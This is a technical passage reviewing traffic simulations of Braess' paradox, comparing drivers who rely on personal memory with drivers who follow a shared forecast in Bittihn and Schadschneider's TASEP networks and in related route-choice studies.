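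Bittihn compares the TASEP with motorway data. In both, the flow of cars rises with density to a single peak and then falls, reaching zero when the road is full. But on a real motorway the first few cars hardly slow each other down, whereas in the TASEP every additional car increases travel times. TASEP cars also have only one speed and no reaction time, so the model can't reproduce jams that form for no visible reason. Bittihn calls the TASEP a vast oversimplification of real traffic but says it covers important features missing from Braess' model.

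### A closed loop

Roads 1 and 3 have 100 cells each, and roads 2 and 4 have 500 each. The length of road 5, the added road, varies between experiments. Four junction cells connect the roads, and each holds only one car. Another cell leads from the destination back to the origin, so every car that finishes a trip, or "round", starts another. When road 5 has 37 cells, the network has 1,242 cells in total, and a round on the new route is about 40 per cent as long as one on either old route.

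The loop keeps the number of cars constant, which allows a fair comparison of the network with and without road 5. Drivers can have memories of past trips only because the loop also brings them back repeatedly.

Drivers in this model set off again as soon as they arrive, so they choose routes one after another instead of all at once each morning. In the theoretical models, simultaneous choice was the main cause of overshooting, but a delay between choosing a route and reaching a road on it can have a similar effect. With 248 cars in the four-link network, a round takes about 764 sweeps at equilibrium, so a driver chooses a route roughly every three sweeps. A driver who picks route 23 needs more than 500 sweeps to reach road 3. About 160 other drivers choose their routes before her car gets there.

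### Finding the equilibria first

Judging whether drivers reach a user optimum requires knowing where the user optima are. No exact formula gives travel times for this network, so the Cologne researchers found the optima by trial. They set the share of drivers on each route themselves instead of letting the drivers choose, ran the simulation, and checked whether travel times on the routes were equal.

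Bittihn and Schadschneider (2018) assigned routes in two ways in *Braess paradox in a network with stochastic dynamics and fixed strategies*. To find the pure optima, they gave every car a permanent route. To find the mixed optima, they had the cars turn at random. At the origin, each car enters road 1 with probability $\gamma$ and road 2 otherwise. At the end of road 1, it enters road 4 with probability $\delta$ and road 5 otherwise. Route 14 therefore carries a share $\gamma\delta$ of the trips, route 23 a share $1-\gamma$, and route 153 a share $\gamma(1-\delta)$.

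For each setting, Bittihn let the network run for at least 500,000 sweeps before measuring anything. If nobody used a route, he sent a single car along it to find out how long it took. He then calculated

$$\Delta T = |T_{14} - T_{23}| + |T_{14} - T_{153}| + |T_{23} - T_{153}|,$$

leaving out unused routes if they were slower. This is the sum that had to stay below 100 for a distribution to count as a user optimum.

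The simplest search varies both shares in steps of 0.1, which takes 121 simulations, and then uses a finer grid around the best point. For 248 cars and a road 5 of 37 cells, the best mixed setting on the coarse grid had a $\Delta T$ of 118, just too high to pass the test. The finer grid gave about 10 at $\gamma = 0.87$ and $\delta = 0.10$. The later article by Bittihn and Schadschneider gives 78 for the same $\gamma$ and $\delta$, so the measured time differences are rather uncertain, although both values pass. Bittihn also used a quicker method, a random walk through the possible shares that favours steps towards more equal times.

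Bittihn and Schadschneider chose four combinations of traffic and road length for their experiments. The times below are the longest on any used route, in sweeps:

| Cars | Cells in road 5 | Pure optimum, four-link | Pure optimum, five-link | Cars on routes 14, 23 and 153 in that optimum | Mixed optimum, five-link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 97 | 692 | 615 | 0, 0, 156 | 615 |
| 154 | 339 | 691 | 670 | 36, 30, 88 | 667 |
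| 248 | 37 | 764 | 978 | 124, 0, 124 or 0, 124, 124 | 895 |
| 712 | 218 | 1,991 | 2,177 | 357, 178, 177 | None |

At equilibrium, the new road helps in the first two cases and causes Braess' paradox in the other two. With 712 cars there is no usable mixed optimum, because random turning produces jams whose length keeps changing, and travel times don't settle.

The case with 248 cars has three equilibria, two pure and one mixed. In one pure equilibrium nobody uses route 23, so all the cars take road 1. In the other nobody uses route 14, so they all take road 3. In the mixed equilibrium, where drivers choose routes at random, 78 per cent of trips use the new route, compared with half in either pure equilibrium, and the longest travel time is 83 sweeps shorter. Random choice made trips longer in Braess' six-car example, but it doesn't do so in every network.

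### One decision, step by step

Once the benchmarks are known, the drivers can choose for themselves. A driver makes her main decision on the cell between the destination and the origin, just before a new round:

1. She estimates the travel time of every route, using her memory or the forecast.
2. With probability 0.1 she ignores the estimates and picks a route at random. All routes are equally likely, including the one she has just used.
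3. Otherwise she calculates $\Delta T$ from her estimates, using the same formula as for the benchmarks. If it is below the switching threshold of 10, she stays on her previous route.
4. If it is above the threshold, she takes the route with the lowest estimate, which may be the one she was already using.
5. If she then finds the way blocked at a junction, she may change her mind.

The last step applies at the origin and, in the five-link network, at the end of road 1. When the first cell of the road the driver wants is occupied, she switches at once if her intended route is not the fastest by her current estimates. If it is the fastest, she waits for a tenth of the time she expects to save, then switches if the cell still hasn't cleared. For example, if she expects to save 150 sweeps, she waits for 15.

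The threshold does not apply at the junctions, so a driver who stayed on a slightly slower route because the difference was too small to matter will abandon it at the first obstacle. At the origin, she compares route 23 with whichever route she intended to take along road 1. At the end of road 1, she can choose only between routes 14 and 153.

Without this rule, the network could gridlock. Since a junction holds one car, a driver waiting to enter a full road also blocks everyone behind her, including those who want the empty road. When Bittihn and Schadschneider gave cars permanent routes, they found complete gridlock over a large range of conditions. The thesis has a misprint in the pseudo-code for the end of road 1, where one line subtracts the time of route 14 from itself, which would make the waiting time zero. By analogy with the other cases, it should subtract route 153's estimated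 time from route 14's.

Bittihn and Schadschneider give reasons for three of the four parameter values. Drivers use their information 90 per cent of the time because commuters mostly want to save time, but studies of real drivers show that they also care about other things. The threshold is 10 because people may not leave their preferred route for a very small saving. Memory covers 30 rounds because a commuter plausibly remembers about a month of trips. They don't explain the waiting factor of 0.1. All four values seem reasonable, but they are assumptions, not estimates from data, and Bittihn left a detailed study of other values to future work.

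In the five-link network, two thirds of the random choices lead to a different route from the one the driver would have taken. Even if all 248 drivers were content with their routes, about 17 would try another one in each round. A strict user optimum, with no switching at all, is therefore impossible in these simulations.

### What a driver with memory knows

A driver with personal memory estimates a route's travel time by averaging the times of her own trips on it during the last 30 rounds. If she hasn't used the route in that period, she uses the time of her most recent trip on it.

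Suppose that a driver took route 14 in 27 of her last 30 rounds, averaging 960 sweeps, and route 153 in the other three, averaging 990. Her last trip on route 23 was 50 rounds ago and took 1,150 sweeps. She will stay on route 14, even if route 23 has been much faster ever since. Each trip on route 14 counts for only 1/27 of her estimate for that route, while her estimate for route 23 depends on a single trip. Drivers' estimates therefore change slowly for familiar routes, but for other routes they can be badly out of date or based on an unrepresentative trip.

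Drivers correct such mistakes mainly through random choices. In the five-link network, a driver picks any particular route at random once in 30 rounds on average. If she otherwise avoids that route, and blocked junctions never force her onto it, she has a 36 per cent chance of not trying it during the 30 rounds her memory covers. Drivers in the two-route model of the previous section had no such gaps in their memory.

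Drivers can't compare routes they have never used, so the simulation needs a warm-up. It begins with cars in random positions and on random routes. Each driver first tries to use every route once. The simulation then continues until every driver has completed at least 30 rounds before it starts recording average travel times. With 712 cars, the warm-up takes much longer because drivers exploring all the routes block each other.

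Drivers who follow the forecast need no warm-up because the cars' positions are known from the start. In mixed populations, Bittihn and Schadschneider give each driver access to only one kind of information, so no driver in the model has to weigh an app against personal experience the way many real commuters do.

### How the forecast works

The forecast applies the travel-time formula for a ring to each road separately. If road $i$ has $L_i$ cells and now holds $n_i$ cars, its predicted time is

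$$T_i = \frac{L_i}{1 - n_i/L_i}.$$

The forecast for a route is the sum of the forecasts for its roads. For example, the forecast for route 153 is $T_1 + T_5 + T_3$. Each time a driver decides, she receives a forecast based on the latest positions, so the forecast may have changed by the time she reconsiders at a junction.

As an illustration, take 248 cars in the network with a road 5 of 37 cells. The car counts here are invented, and the second pair of columns shows what happens if ten cars are on road 2 instead of road 1:

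| Road | Cells | Cars | Forecast | Cars after the change | Forecast after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 500 | 70 | 333 |
| 2 | 500 | 26 | 527 | 36 | 539 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 167 | 40 | 167 |
| 4 | 500 | 90 | 610 | 90 | 610 |
| 5 | 37 | 12 | 55 | 12 | 55 |
| **Route 14** | | | **1,110** | | **943** |
| **Route 23** | | | **694** | | **705** |
| **Route 153** | | | **721** | | **555** |

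At first, route 23 looks fastest. The sum of the differences between the three forecasts is 831, far above the threshold, so any driver who consults the forecast takes route 23. Counting random choices, she takes it with a probability of 93 per cent. After the change, she takes route 153 with the same probability.

Ten cars are only 4 per cent of the traffic, and moving two would have been enough to make route 153 the fastest, because the formula is very sensitive when a road is nearly full. With 80 cars on road 1, one car more or less changes the forecast by about 25 sweeps, compared with only about one on road 2. Followers who decide at about the same time see nearly the same numbers, so a small shift in traffic can redirect almost all of them, which is how overreaction could arise in this model.

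The formula assumes that the number of cars on each road will stay the same, although Bittihn and Schadschneider call this information predictive. In the example, a driver who takes route 23 will spend about 527 sweeps on road 2 before she reaches road 3, and by then most of the 40 cars now on road 3 will have left. The forecast also does not account for how other drivers will respond to it, so it is not consistent in Bottom's sense.

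The forecast also leaves out waiting times at the junctions and assumes that the cars on each road are evenly spread, which can be badly wrong when cars queue. Suppose the 90 cars on road 4 can leave only slowly, and 45 of them are queuing in the last 50 cells while the other 45 are spread over the first 450. The TASEP formula then gives 500 sweeps for each part, or 1,000 in total, but the forecast for the whole road is still 610. In the five-link simulations with 248 cars, the forecast for route 153 was sometimes wrong by more than 100 per cent.

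## Forecast followers and drivers with memory compared in the same network

Bittihn and Schadschneider simulated each of their four combinations of traffic and road length with every driver following the forecast, and again with every driver relying on memory. They did this with and without road 5 and compared the results with the equilibria they had found by assigning routes themselves.

They call the four combinations states 1 to 4. At equilibrium, road 5 shortens trips in states 1 and 2 and lengthens them in states 3 and 4. The table gives the longest equilibrium time on any used route, in sweeps, and what happened in the five-link network when drivers chose for themselves:

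| State | Cars | Cells in road 5 | Equilibrium time, four-link | Equilibrium time, five-link | Everyone follows the forecast | Everyone uses memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | 97 | 692 | 615 | Stable equilibrium; road 5 shortens trips | Equilibrium with small fluctuations; road 5 shortens trips |
| 2 | 154 | 339 | 691 | 670 | Swings around the equilibrium; road 5 lengthens trips | Equilibrium with small fluctuations; road 5 shortens trips |
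| 3 | 248 | 37 | 764 | 978 (pure), 895 (mixed) | Strong swings around a pure equilibrium; road 5 lengthens trips | Close to the same pure equilibrium; road 5 lengthens trips |
| 4 | 712 | 218 | 1,991 | 2,177 | Strong swings and unequal times; road 5 lengthens trips on two of the three routes | Equilibrium on average, with lasting fluctuations; road 5 lengthens trips |

Drivers with memory came close to an expected equilibrium in all four states. In the five-link network, forecast followers settled at such an equilibrium only in state 1. Bittihn and Schadschneider conclude that forecasts produce a stable equilibrium at low densities, but that traffic at higher densities reaches it only on average. State 2 doesn't fit this conclusion, because forecast followers didn't settle there even though its five-link network has the lowest density of the four, with 0.10 cars per cell compared with 0.12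 in state 1. Something other than overall density must explain the difference between these two states.

### Why the forecast works on two routes

Without road 5, the forecast's followers split about evenly between the two old routes in every state, and the routes' average travel times became equal. These times matched the benchmark in states 1 to 3 and were slightly above it in state 4, where cars queue in front of the destination. Bittihn counted individual switches in state 3 and found that almost nobody changed route.

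Bittihn and Schadschneider call this unsurprising, because the two routes are equally long and a forecast that counts cars will always favour the emptier one. But symmetry can't be the whole explanation. When Bittihn instead showed every driver on the same two routes how long the latest completed trip on each had taken, the cars swung back and forth between the routes. The average times still became equal, but at a much higher value than at equilibrium. The six drivers who all alternated between Braess' two routes had the same problem.

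A likely reason for the difference is how quickly each kind of information responds to a driver's choice. A trip has to end before its duration can influence anyone, whereas the forecast counts a car as soon as it enters the first road. One more car on a road of density $\rho$ adds about

$$\frac{1}{(1-\rho)^2}$$

sweeps to the forecast, however long the road is. With 248 cars divided evenly, each road is about one fifth full, so each extra car adds about 1.6 sweeps to its route's forecast until it arrives. If one route has four cars more than its half, the forecasts differ by about 12 sweeps. That exceeds the switching threshold of 10, and the next drivers take the other route until the balance returns. They adjust almost one at a time, which is close to the condition under which Rosenthal's potential guarantees convergence.

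In state 3, Bittihn found slightly larger fluctuations on the two old routes when everybody relied on memory than with the forecast. In state 4, even after the warm-up, the average times of drivers with memory took relatively long to become equal. A driver who averages a month of trips corrects an imbalance slowly. That slowness has no obvious benefit on two routes with an up-to-the-minute forecast.

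### What happens when there is a third route

State 1 is the easiest test for the forecast, because the same route is best for everyone. With all 156 cars on the new route, 153, the travel-time formula gives about 207 sweeps for road 1 and 615 for the whole route. A driver who turned onto the empty road 4 would need about $207 + 500 = 707$ sweeps. The new route is still the fastest when everybody takes it, so it does no harm if all drivers follow the forecast. Drivers with memory also found this equilibrium. Their trips on the new route took slightly less time than the benchmark, probably because about one driver in 15 chose an old route at random and left more room for the others.

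In state 3 drivers have to divide themselves between routes. Forecast followers and drivers with memory ended up near the same pure equilibrium, with about half the cars on route 14, half on route 153 and very few on route 23. Average times on the two main routes lay between the mixed benchmark of 895 sweeps and the pure benchmark of 978. Braess' paradox therefore occurred in both populations, since trips took at least 17 per cent longer than the 764 sweeps drivers needed before the road opened.

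The vast majority of drivers with memory kept their routes from one round to the next, and the travel times on routes 14 and 153 were almost exactly equal. Among drivers who followed the forecast, Bittihn found that about as many switched as stayed, and the two times were close but unequal. The model's random choices account for switching by only about 7 per cent of drivers.

Drivers could switch that often without responding together. If each of the 248 drivers tossed a coin between routes 14 and 153, about half would also switch every round, but the number on each route would typically differ from 124 by only about eight cars. Bittihn and Schadschneider describe the fluctuations in this state as strong, which suggests that many drivers moved in the same direction at once. Bittihn's thesis calls them minor, though in comparison with the much larger swings under shared past times.

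Neither population found the faster mixed equilibrium or the other pure equilibrium, where routes 23 and 153 share the traffic. Bittihn suggests that different starting conditions might lead to one of these. This is less likely given the later article, which reports that numerous runs with other random seeds behaved the same way. In this model, the seed also determines where the cars start. The decision rule may favour road 1, because a driver who has taken road 1 can still change between routes 14 and 153 at its end, while a driver on road 2 has no further choice.

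In state 4, drivers with memory reached average times almost equal to the expected 2,177, although their route shares kept fluctuating. Among drivers who followed the forecast, the shares swung strongly around values slightly off the benchmark, and the average times on the three routes still differed. Routes 23 and 153 took longer than the routes of the four-link network, but route 14 took less time. Bittihn and Schadschneider call this "a kind of Braess behaviour". It is a weaker version of the paradox because some drivers gained from the new road.

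By the three standards of convergence set out earlier, the five-link results look like this:

| State and information | Are average times equal on the used routes? | Are route shares steady? | Have drivers stopped switching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, forecast | Yes, with one main route | Yes | Nearly, since almost all take one route |
| 1, memory | Yes, with one main route | Yes, apart from small fluctuations | Nearly, since almost all take one route |
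| 2, forecast | Close but unequal | No | Not reported |
| 2, memory | Almost | Yes, apart from small fluctuations | Not reported |
| 3, forecast | Close but unequal | No | No, about half switch each round |
| 3, memory | Almost exactly | Yes, apart from small fluctuations | Mostly |
| 4, forecast | No | No | Not reported |
| 4, memory | Almost | No, but they average out near the benchmark | Not reported |

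Bittihn and Schadschneider mostly use the first standard when they write that drivers realise a user optimum "on average". This standard is lenient, and "close but unequal" averages might even pass the 100-sweep test used for the benchmarks. The forecast fails the second standard in three of the four five-link networks. No drivers can meet the third standard because their choices are random.

### How the forecast turned a useful road into a harmful one

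State 2 is the only case where the kind of information drivers used determined whether the road was worth building. In this state, the new route is about 90 per cent as long as the old ones, and at equilibrium it cuts the longest trip by 21 sweeps.

Drivers with memory achieved that gain, with average times on all three routes almost equal to the benchmark and below those of the four-link network. When everyone followed the forecast, the route shares oscillated around the same equilibrium values, but trips took longer than they had without the road. In their main discussion, Bittihn and Schadschneider describe routes 14 and 23 as slower than before, and in the caption to their results they also include the new route.

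In the TASEP, unlike in Braess' original example, travel times rise more and more steeply with traffic, so drivers lose more time in busy periods than they save in quiet ones. This is why they can lose so much time even when their route shares are right on average.

A rough calculation shows that modest swings could be enough. At the state 2 equilibrium, the two short roads hold about 25 cars each, and the formula gives a travel time of 133 sweeps on each. If the number of cars on a short road alternates slowly between 15 and 35, the travel time alternates between 118 and 154 sweeps. The average over all trips is 141, because more drivers pass through in the busy periods. A driver on the new route uses both short roads and so loses about 15 of the 21 sweeps gained from road 5. Swings on the other roads would add to the loss.

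In their study of fixed routes, Bittihn and Schadschneider classify states like state 2 as "E5 optimal", which means that the user equilibrium of the five-link network is also its system optimum. They define the system optimum as the distribution of drivers that minimizes the longest travel time on any used route, so any other steady distribution makes the slowest route slower. In state 3, however, the system optimum leaves road 5 empty, and departing from equilibrium may save drivers time.

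In a later summary, Bittihn and Schadschneider describe state 2 as a case in which forecast followers produced a Braess state where the benchmarks had predicted shorter trips. But forecast followers lose time in state 2 because they don't settle at the user equilibrium, which is a good one. In state 3, as in Braess' example, drivers lose time because they come close to a user equilibrium that is bad for all of them. A planner who assumed equilibrium would therefore correctly predict longer trips in state 3 but incorrectly predict shorter ones in state 2.

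The result is more likely to hold for other small gains than for large ones. Road 5 saves 77 sweeps at equilibrium in state 1 and only 21 in state 2, or about 3 per cent of a trip, so the fluctuations did not have to add much travel time to cancel the saving. Bittihn and Schadschneider plot the average times without giving numerical values, so it is hard to say how large the loss was.

### Whether bad forecasts cause the swings

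Bittihn and Schadschneider suggest that the swings come from inaccurate forecasts. To check, they saved the forecast each driver saw before a round and compared it with the time the trip really took:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{T_\text{forecast} - T_\text{actual}}{T_\text{actual}}.$$

In state 1 the forecast errors stayed below 15 per cent in both networks. In state 2 the forecasts were accurate on the two old routes, but with road 5 they were wrong by up to almost 30 per cent in either direction. In state 3 they were fairly accurate without road 5, but with it they were at times wrong by more than 100 per cent. In state 4 they were too low in both networks. The results for the first three states support the explanation, since the swings appear where the forecasts are poor.

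*Braess Paradox in a network of totally asymmetric exclusion processes* (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2016) tested the formula behind the forecast on a single road of 100 cells, with cars entering at one end and leaving at the other. The formula worked well except near a change in the traffic pattern, especially when a jam covered part of the road and its back end moved back and forth. Two drivers who enter such a road at different times can have very different trips. On a single road, this kind of moving jam occurs only when cars enter and leave at exactly matching rates, but in a network it can occur over a wide range of densities.

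Comparing the formula with the simulated benchmarks shows how much error the queues at junctions cause. With half the cars spread evenly over one old route (604 cells, including the junctions and the cell that closes the loop), the formula gives about 760 sweeps for 248 cars in the network, close to the benchmark of 764. For 712 cars, the formula gives about 1,470 sweeps, but the benchmark is 1,991. Bittihn and Schadschneider attribute the gap to jams in front of the destination, which begin to matter at a density of about 0.2.

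State 4 also shows that inaccurate forecasts alone aren't enough to cause large swings. In its four-link network, the forecasts were consistently too low, yet the fluctuations remained small. A driver compares routes, so an error that affects both equally doesn't change which one she takes. A constant error on one route would shift the split between them, but it wouldn't by itself make drivers swing back and forth, because the error has to change over time to do that.

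The errors in state 3 did change over time. When the forecast for route 153 was too high, the forecast for route 14 was too low, and vice versa. Bittihn and Schadschneider say this pattern could cause the fluctuations, but it could equally result from them. Suppose road 3 is almost full and the forecast for route 153 rises sharply. Followers choose route 14, road 3 empties, and the few drivers who took route 153 anyway arrive much sooner than predicted. Those on route 14 are delayed by all the others who made the same choice and arrive later than predicted. Overreaction would therefore produce the same pattern of errors even if the formula were perfectly accurate for unchanging traffic.

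Errors of more than 100 per cent must come from forecasts that were more than twice the actual time, since a forecast more than 100 per cent too low would be negative. Few followers would choose a route with such a forecast, so most of these measurements probably come from drivers who took the route at random or switched to it at a blocked junction. The error check covers only the routes drivers took, so it leaves out the followers whom the forecast misled into avoiding the route.

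### What else differs between the two populations

Drivers with memory differ from forecast followers in that their information is private, slow to change and based on real trips. The experiment can't show which of these differences makes memory steadier in the five-link network.

A shared forecast makes it easy for drivers to overreact, but it isn't enough to cause overreaction. In the four-link results, all the drivers saw the same forecast, and their route choices hardly fluctuated.

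The layout of the five-link network suggests that delay also matters. Routes 14 and 153 both begin with road 1, so the difference between their forecasts depends only on the cars on roads 3, 4 and 5. A driver who chooses between these two routes therefore doesn't affect that difference until she reaches the end of road 1.

That delay is substantial in state 3. When all 248 cars use road 1 and a round takes 978 sweeps, one car enters the road about every four sweeps. That is roughly the most a TASEP road can carry, and a road at that limit is about half full, so about 50 drivers are on road 1 at any moment. They have already chosen one of the two routes but are not yet counted in the comparison. If the forecast favours route 153, all the followers among them may have chosen it before the first of them affects the forecast. Some will switch routes at the end of road 1, but only if their way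 is blocked.

In state 2 the same estimate gives about 25 drivers on road 1. State 1 has a delay too, but it does no harm because route 153 stays the best choice. The four-link network has no shared first road, so it has no such delay. This explanation fits the pattern of stable and unstable cases better than density does, but it is an inference from the layout that Bittihn and Schadschneider did not test.

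Work on other networks supports the idea that delayed route information can cause congestion. *Obscuring digital route-choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021), which uses a two-road model and agent-based simulations of a road network, finds that averaging the information over a long enough period, or having fewer vehicles follow it, may prevent this congestion. Drivers with personal memory also average their information, so their stability might come more from the averaging than from the differences between their memories.

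Frequent switching may also disturb traffic for reasons unrelated to forecasts. Bittihn and Schadschneider compared fixed routes with random turning in a four-link network of 622 cars, with equal numbers on average taking each route. With fixed routes, the rear end of each jam stayed in one place and travel times were stable. With random turning, the jams shifted position, growing on one route as they shrank on the other. Drivers with memory mostly keep their routes, at least in state 3, so they resemble the fixed-route case. Habit could therefore make travel times more predictable at high densities even if drivers' estimates were no better.

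Three changes to the simulation would help separate these causes. Researchers could give all drivers the same 30-round average, which would keep the slow response but remove the private memories. They could add a different random error to each follower's forecast, so that drivers no longer respond in unison. They could also count drivers on road 1 towards the routes they have chosen, which would remove most of the delay. If the swings in state 3 continued after this last change, delay could not be their main cause.

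### How far the four states can be generalised

Each of the four states is one combination of traffic volume and road 5 length, both of which can vary continuously in the model. Bittihn and Schadschneider picked the states to represent different equilibrium outcomes, which is sensible for a first test but doesn't show where the forecast stops working. States 1 and 2 have almost the same number of cars but very different results, so the boundary could lie anywhere between road lengths of 97 and 339 cells, and there could be more than one.

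All the runs also use the same values for the decision rule. The threshold of 10 sweeps seems particularly important for state 2, since it is almost half the gain from the new road. A shorter memory might also make drivers less steady, as it does in the two-route model.

Each published graph shows a single run. Bittihn and Schadschneider checked the results with other random seeds and saw only minor variations, so the qualitative results are probably not due to chance. But they don't report how much the average times or the size of the swings varied between runs. That matters most in state 2, where the road's whole benefit is about 3 per cent. Forecast followers also have no warm-up, so their average times include the initial disorder. Its effect on the averages should fade in a long run, and it can't explain swings that continue to the end.

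Finally, all the drivers in a run follow the same rule with the same parameters, so when the forecasts differ enough to justify a switch, they justify it for every follower at once. Real commuters differ in how much time they want to save before they change route. That could make the swings smaller, so these simulations may exaggerate how unstable forecast followers are.

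## Other simulations that support or contradict the stabilising effect of memory

In the five-link Cologne simulations, drivers with private memories came close to equilibrium in all four test cases, whereas drivers who followed the forecast did so in only one. Researchers who used other traffic models and other kinds of memory got mixed results. Shared past travel times are a useful first comparison because, like memories, they come from trips already made, but every driver sees the same ones.

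### Shared past times on two equal routes

In *Decision dynamics in a traffic scenario*, Wahle, Bazzan and colleagues (2000) simulated drivers who choose between two identical routes. A board at the entrance shows the travel time of the last car to finish each route. Some drivers always take the route with the shorter posted time, and the rest choose at random. The cars follow the Nagel-Schreckenberg model, a relative of the TASEP in which a car can move several cells per step. Each car speeds up when it can, brakes when it must, and sometimes slows down at random.

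The travel times on the two routes oscillated, one rising as the other fell, whereas at equilibrium they would be equal and constant. The information made traffic worse overall. A 2002 article by the same group also describes this pattern.

The oscillation occurs because the information is out of date. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2009), in *Prediction feedback in intelligent traffic systems*, simulated a version of this scenario with routes of 2,000 cells, a top speed of three cells per step and one new car per step. In light traffic a car covered about 2.75 cells per step, so a trip took roughly 730 steps. Half the drivers followed the board. If it favoured route A, about 360 of them could choose A before the first one finished and reported a travel time.

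The board shows the times of cars that entered route A before the rush until the slow times finally appear. Drivers who follow it then all turn to route B, but the cars already on A keep reporting slow trips long after new arrivals have thinned out. By the time A looks attractive again, B is full. Congestion makes this worse because trips on a jammed route take longer, so their reported times are older.

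How old must information be to cause this? *Obscuring digital route-choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* treats the delay as a quantity that can vary freely. Cars arrive at a constant rate and choose between two equal roads by a logit rule, using travel times that are $\tau$ time units old. One time unit is the length of a trip on an empty road. At an arrival rate of 1.1, about 85 per cent of what the two roads can carry, linearising the model's equations around the equal split gives

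$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx -0.31\,\delta(t) - 0.51\,\delta(t-\tau),$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the numbers of cars on the two roads. The first term is helpful at any delay, since a fuller road lets more cars out. The second is the drivers' response to an old difference. By this calculation the equal split becomes unstable when $\tau$ exceeds about 5.5, or more than three times the 1.6 units that a trip takes at equilibrium.

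A delay of one trip isn't always enough to cause lasting swings. The drivers in this model are not very sensitive to travel time, since only 73 per cent of them take a road that looks a full time unit faster. If they were a little over twice as sensitive, a delay of one trip would be just enough to cause lasting swings. Wahle and colleagues' informed drivers are far more sensitive than that, because they always take the faster route, however small the difference.

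Beyond the critical delay, the swings grow until both roads jam. An overfull road lets out fewer cars than a moderately full one, so once a swing is large enough to overfill a road, the road stays jammed.

The model also helps explain when memory should be useful. Averaging travel times over a long period prevents congestion if the information is already old. At a delay of 10 units, almost any averaging period helps. At 5 units, only long periods help, and at 1 unit, any averaging makes the roads jam at lower arrival rates. Averaging has this effect because it adds further delay. The data in a 50-unit average are, on average, 25 units older than the latest observation. Simulations of individual vehicles on a five-by-five grid of streets showed the same pattern. The pattern is also consistent with the Cologne results on the two old routes, where the forecast was nearly up to date and drivers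 with memory fluctuated slightly more than drivers who followed the forecast.

### Unequal routes and better signals

In *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information*, Davis (2009) studied the more general case of two routes that differ. The main route is a two-lane motorway with a stalled vehicle in the right lane, which drivers can avoid by taking a slower bypass. Drivers compare recent average travel times on the two routes. Davis gave each completed trip a weight of one tenth in the average to smooth out random variation.

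Travel time on the motorway still oscillated strongly. A weight of one tenth stabilised traffic in the two-route model of memory, but that weight applied to a whole day's traffic, not to a single car as it does here. At the flows Davis simulated, ten cars finish in less than a minute, while a trip on the three-kilometre route takes about two minutes. The average therefore covers too short a period to offset the delay. Each oscillation lasted about 1,000 seconds, much longer than the delay, because the jam behind the stalled vehicle took a long time to clear.

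Davis then replaced travel times with counts of the vehicles on the motorway. In one experiment, a hypothetical control system diverted cars to keep the count near a target. With a target of 25 vehicles, motorway trips averaged 111 seconds and the bypass took 119, so diverted drivers had longer trips on average. With a target of 30, the averages were almost equal, at 120 and 119 seconds. But the motorway time fluctuated irregularly between a free-flowing and a congested value, so drivers had reached equilibrium only by the lenient standard of equal average times.

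Davis's simulation had no steady equilibrium to reach. When Davis closed the bypass, motorway travel times jumped as the flow rose from 455 to 460 vehicles per hour per lane. The equilibrium flow would have to lie within that jump, where traffic appears to be unstable. Beckmann's existence proof does not apply here because it assumes that travel times vary continuously with traffic.

Davis' most successful scheme uses shared memory. For every completed motorway trip, the system records how many vehicles were on the motorway when the trip began and whether it was slower than the bypass. It averages these vehicle counts separately for the slow trips and the fast ones. A new driver takes the bypass if the current number of vehicles on the motorway is above the midpoint between the two averages.

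With the stalled vehicle, this produced a fairly steady state in which the motorway was about 10 per cent faster than the bypass. When Davis replaced the vehicle with a slow zone at the end of the motorway, which removed the abrupt jump, the two travel times became virtually identical in less than an hour. Sharing past experience therefore needn't cause oscillation. In Davis's simulation, the record links each past trip to the traffic at its start, and a driver compares that traffic with the traffic now, so the age of the trip matters much less.

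Other researchers tried to remove the oscillation by changing what the board displays. Proposals included the mean speed on each route and a "congestion coefficient", the sum of the squared lengths of all the queues. Dong and colleagues simulated traffic 60 steps ahead and displayed the predicted coefficient. In their network, where both routes share one exit, traffic oscillated when the board showed travel times, mean speeds or current coefficients, but was much steadier when it showed predicted coefficients.

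They count this as a clear success because traffic flow was also the highest of the four. But flow is density times speed, and it rose only because the routes held more cars, up to about 780 compared with as few as 290. The mean speed was the lowest of the four, so drivers had steadier but slower trips. The results also don't establish that trips on the two routes took equally long.

*Route guidance strategies revisited* (He, Jia and Guan, 2013) tested whether eight such designs equalised travel times. With identical routes and separate exits, all but the one that showed the latest completed trip came close to doing so. When cars on one route slowed down at random twice as often as those on the other, only the design based on mean speed still led to nearly equal travel times. Six of the other designs kept sending about half the cars down each route because the quantities they measured did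 not reflect how fast the cars were moving.

They also point out that on identical routes a coin toss or strict alternation would work as well as these designs. A successful test on two equal routes is therefore weak evidence that any kind of information works, including the Cologne forecast. Mean-speed information worked partly because the two routes were equally long; on routes of different lengths, equal speeds would mean unequal travel times.

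### A Braess network in which memory seems to fail

The most direct challenge to the Cologne result on memory comes from a paper that Schadschneider himself co-authored, *Exploring the Braess Paradox* (Lassarre, Schadschneider and Tordeux, 2025). It simulates another closed Braess network, but with queues instead of rows of cells. Each old route combines a city road with a motorway, and a new shortcut that takes no time joins the two city roads into a third route.

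A motorway trip takes one time unit on average, however many cars are on it. A city road releases one car at a time, 100 per time unit on average, so a driver with $n$ cars in the queue needs about $n/100$ time units. All these times are exponentially distributed. Cars that finish a trip return to the origin, so the total number stays constant. Lassarre and colleagues ran the model with 10 to 440 vehicles, in steps of 10.

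They derived the equilibrium by requiring the flow into each road to equal the flow out of it. With $N$ vehicles, the paradox occurs between $N = 100$ and $N = 400$, and it is most severe at 200, where the shortcut doubles everyone's travel time:

| Vehicles | Time without the shortcut | Equilibrium time with it | Vehicles using the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 150 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 150 |
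| 200 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 300 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Below 200 vehicles, everyone takes the shortcut, and all the cars queue in the city. Above 200, the city queues are long enough that some drivers return to the motorways. From 400 vehicles on, the shortcut no longer offers any saving, so nobody uses it at equilibrium.

Lassarre and colleagues then compared five ways of choosing a route:

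| How drivers choose | Result compared with equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Each driver has a fixed route | Matches on average |
| Each driver picks at random, with fixed probabilities | Matches on average |
| Fastest route by current queues, chosen at the origin | Paradox weaker at medium densities and stronger at high ones |
| The same, with a second choice at the end of the first city road | Average time nearly matches, but drivers underuse the shortcut |
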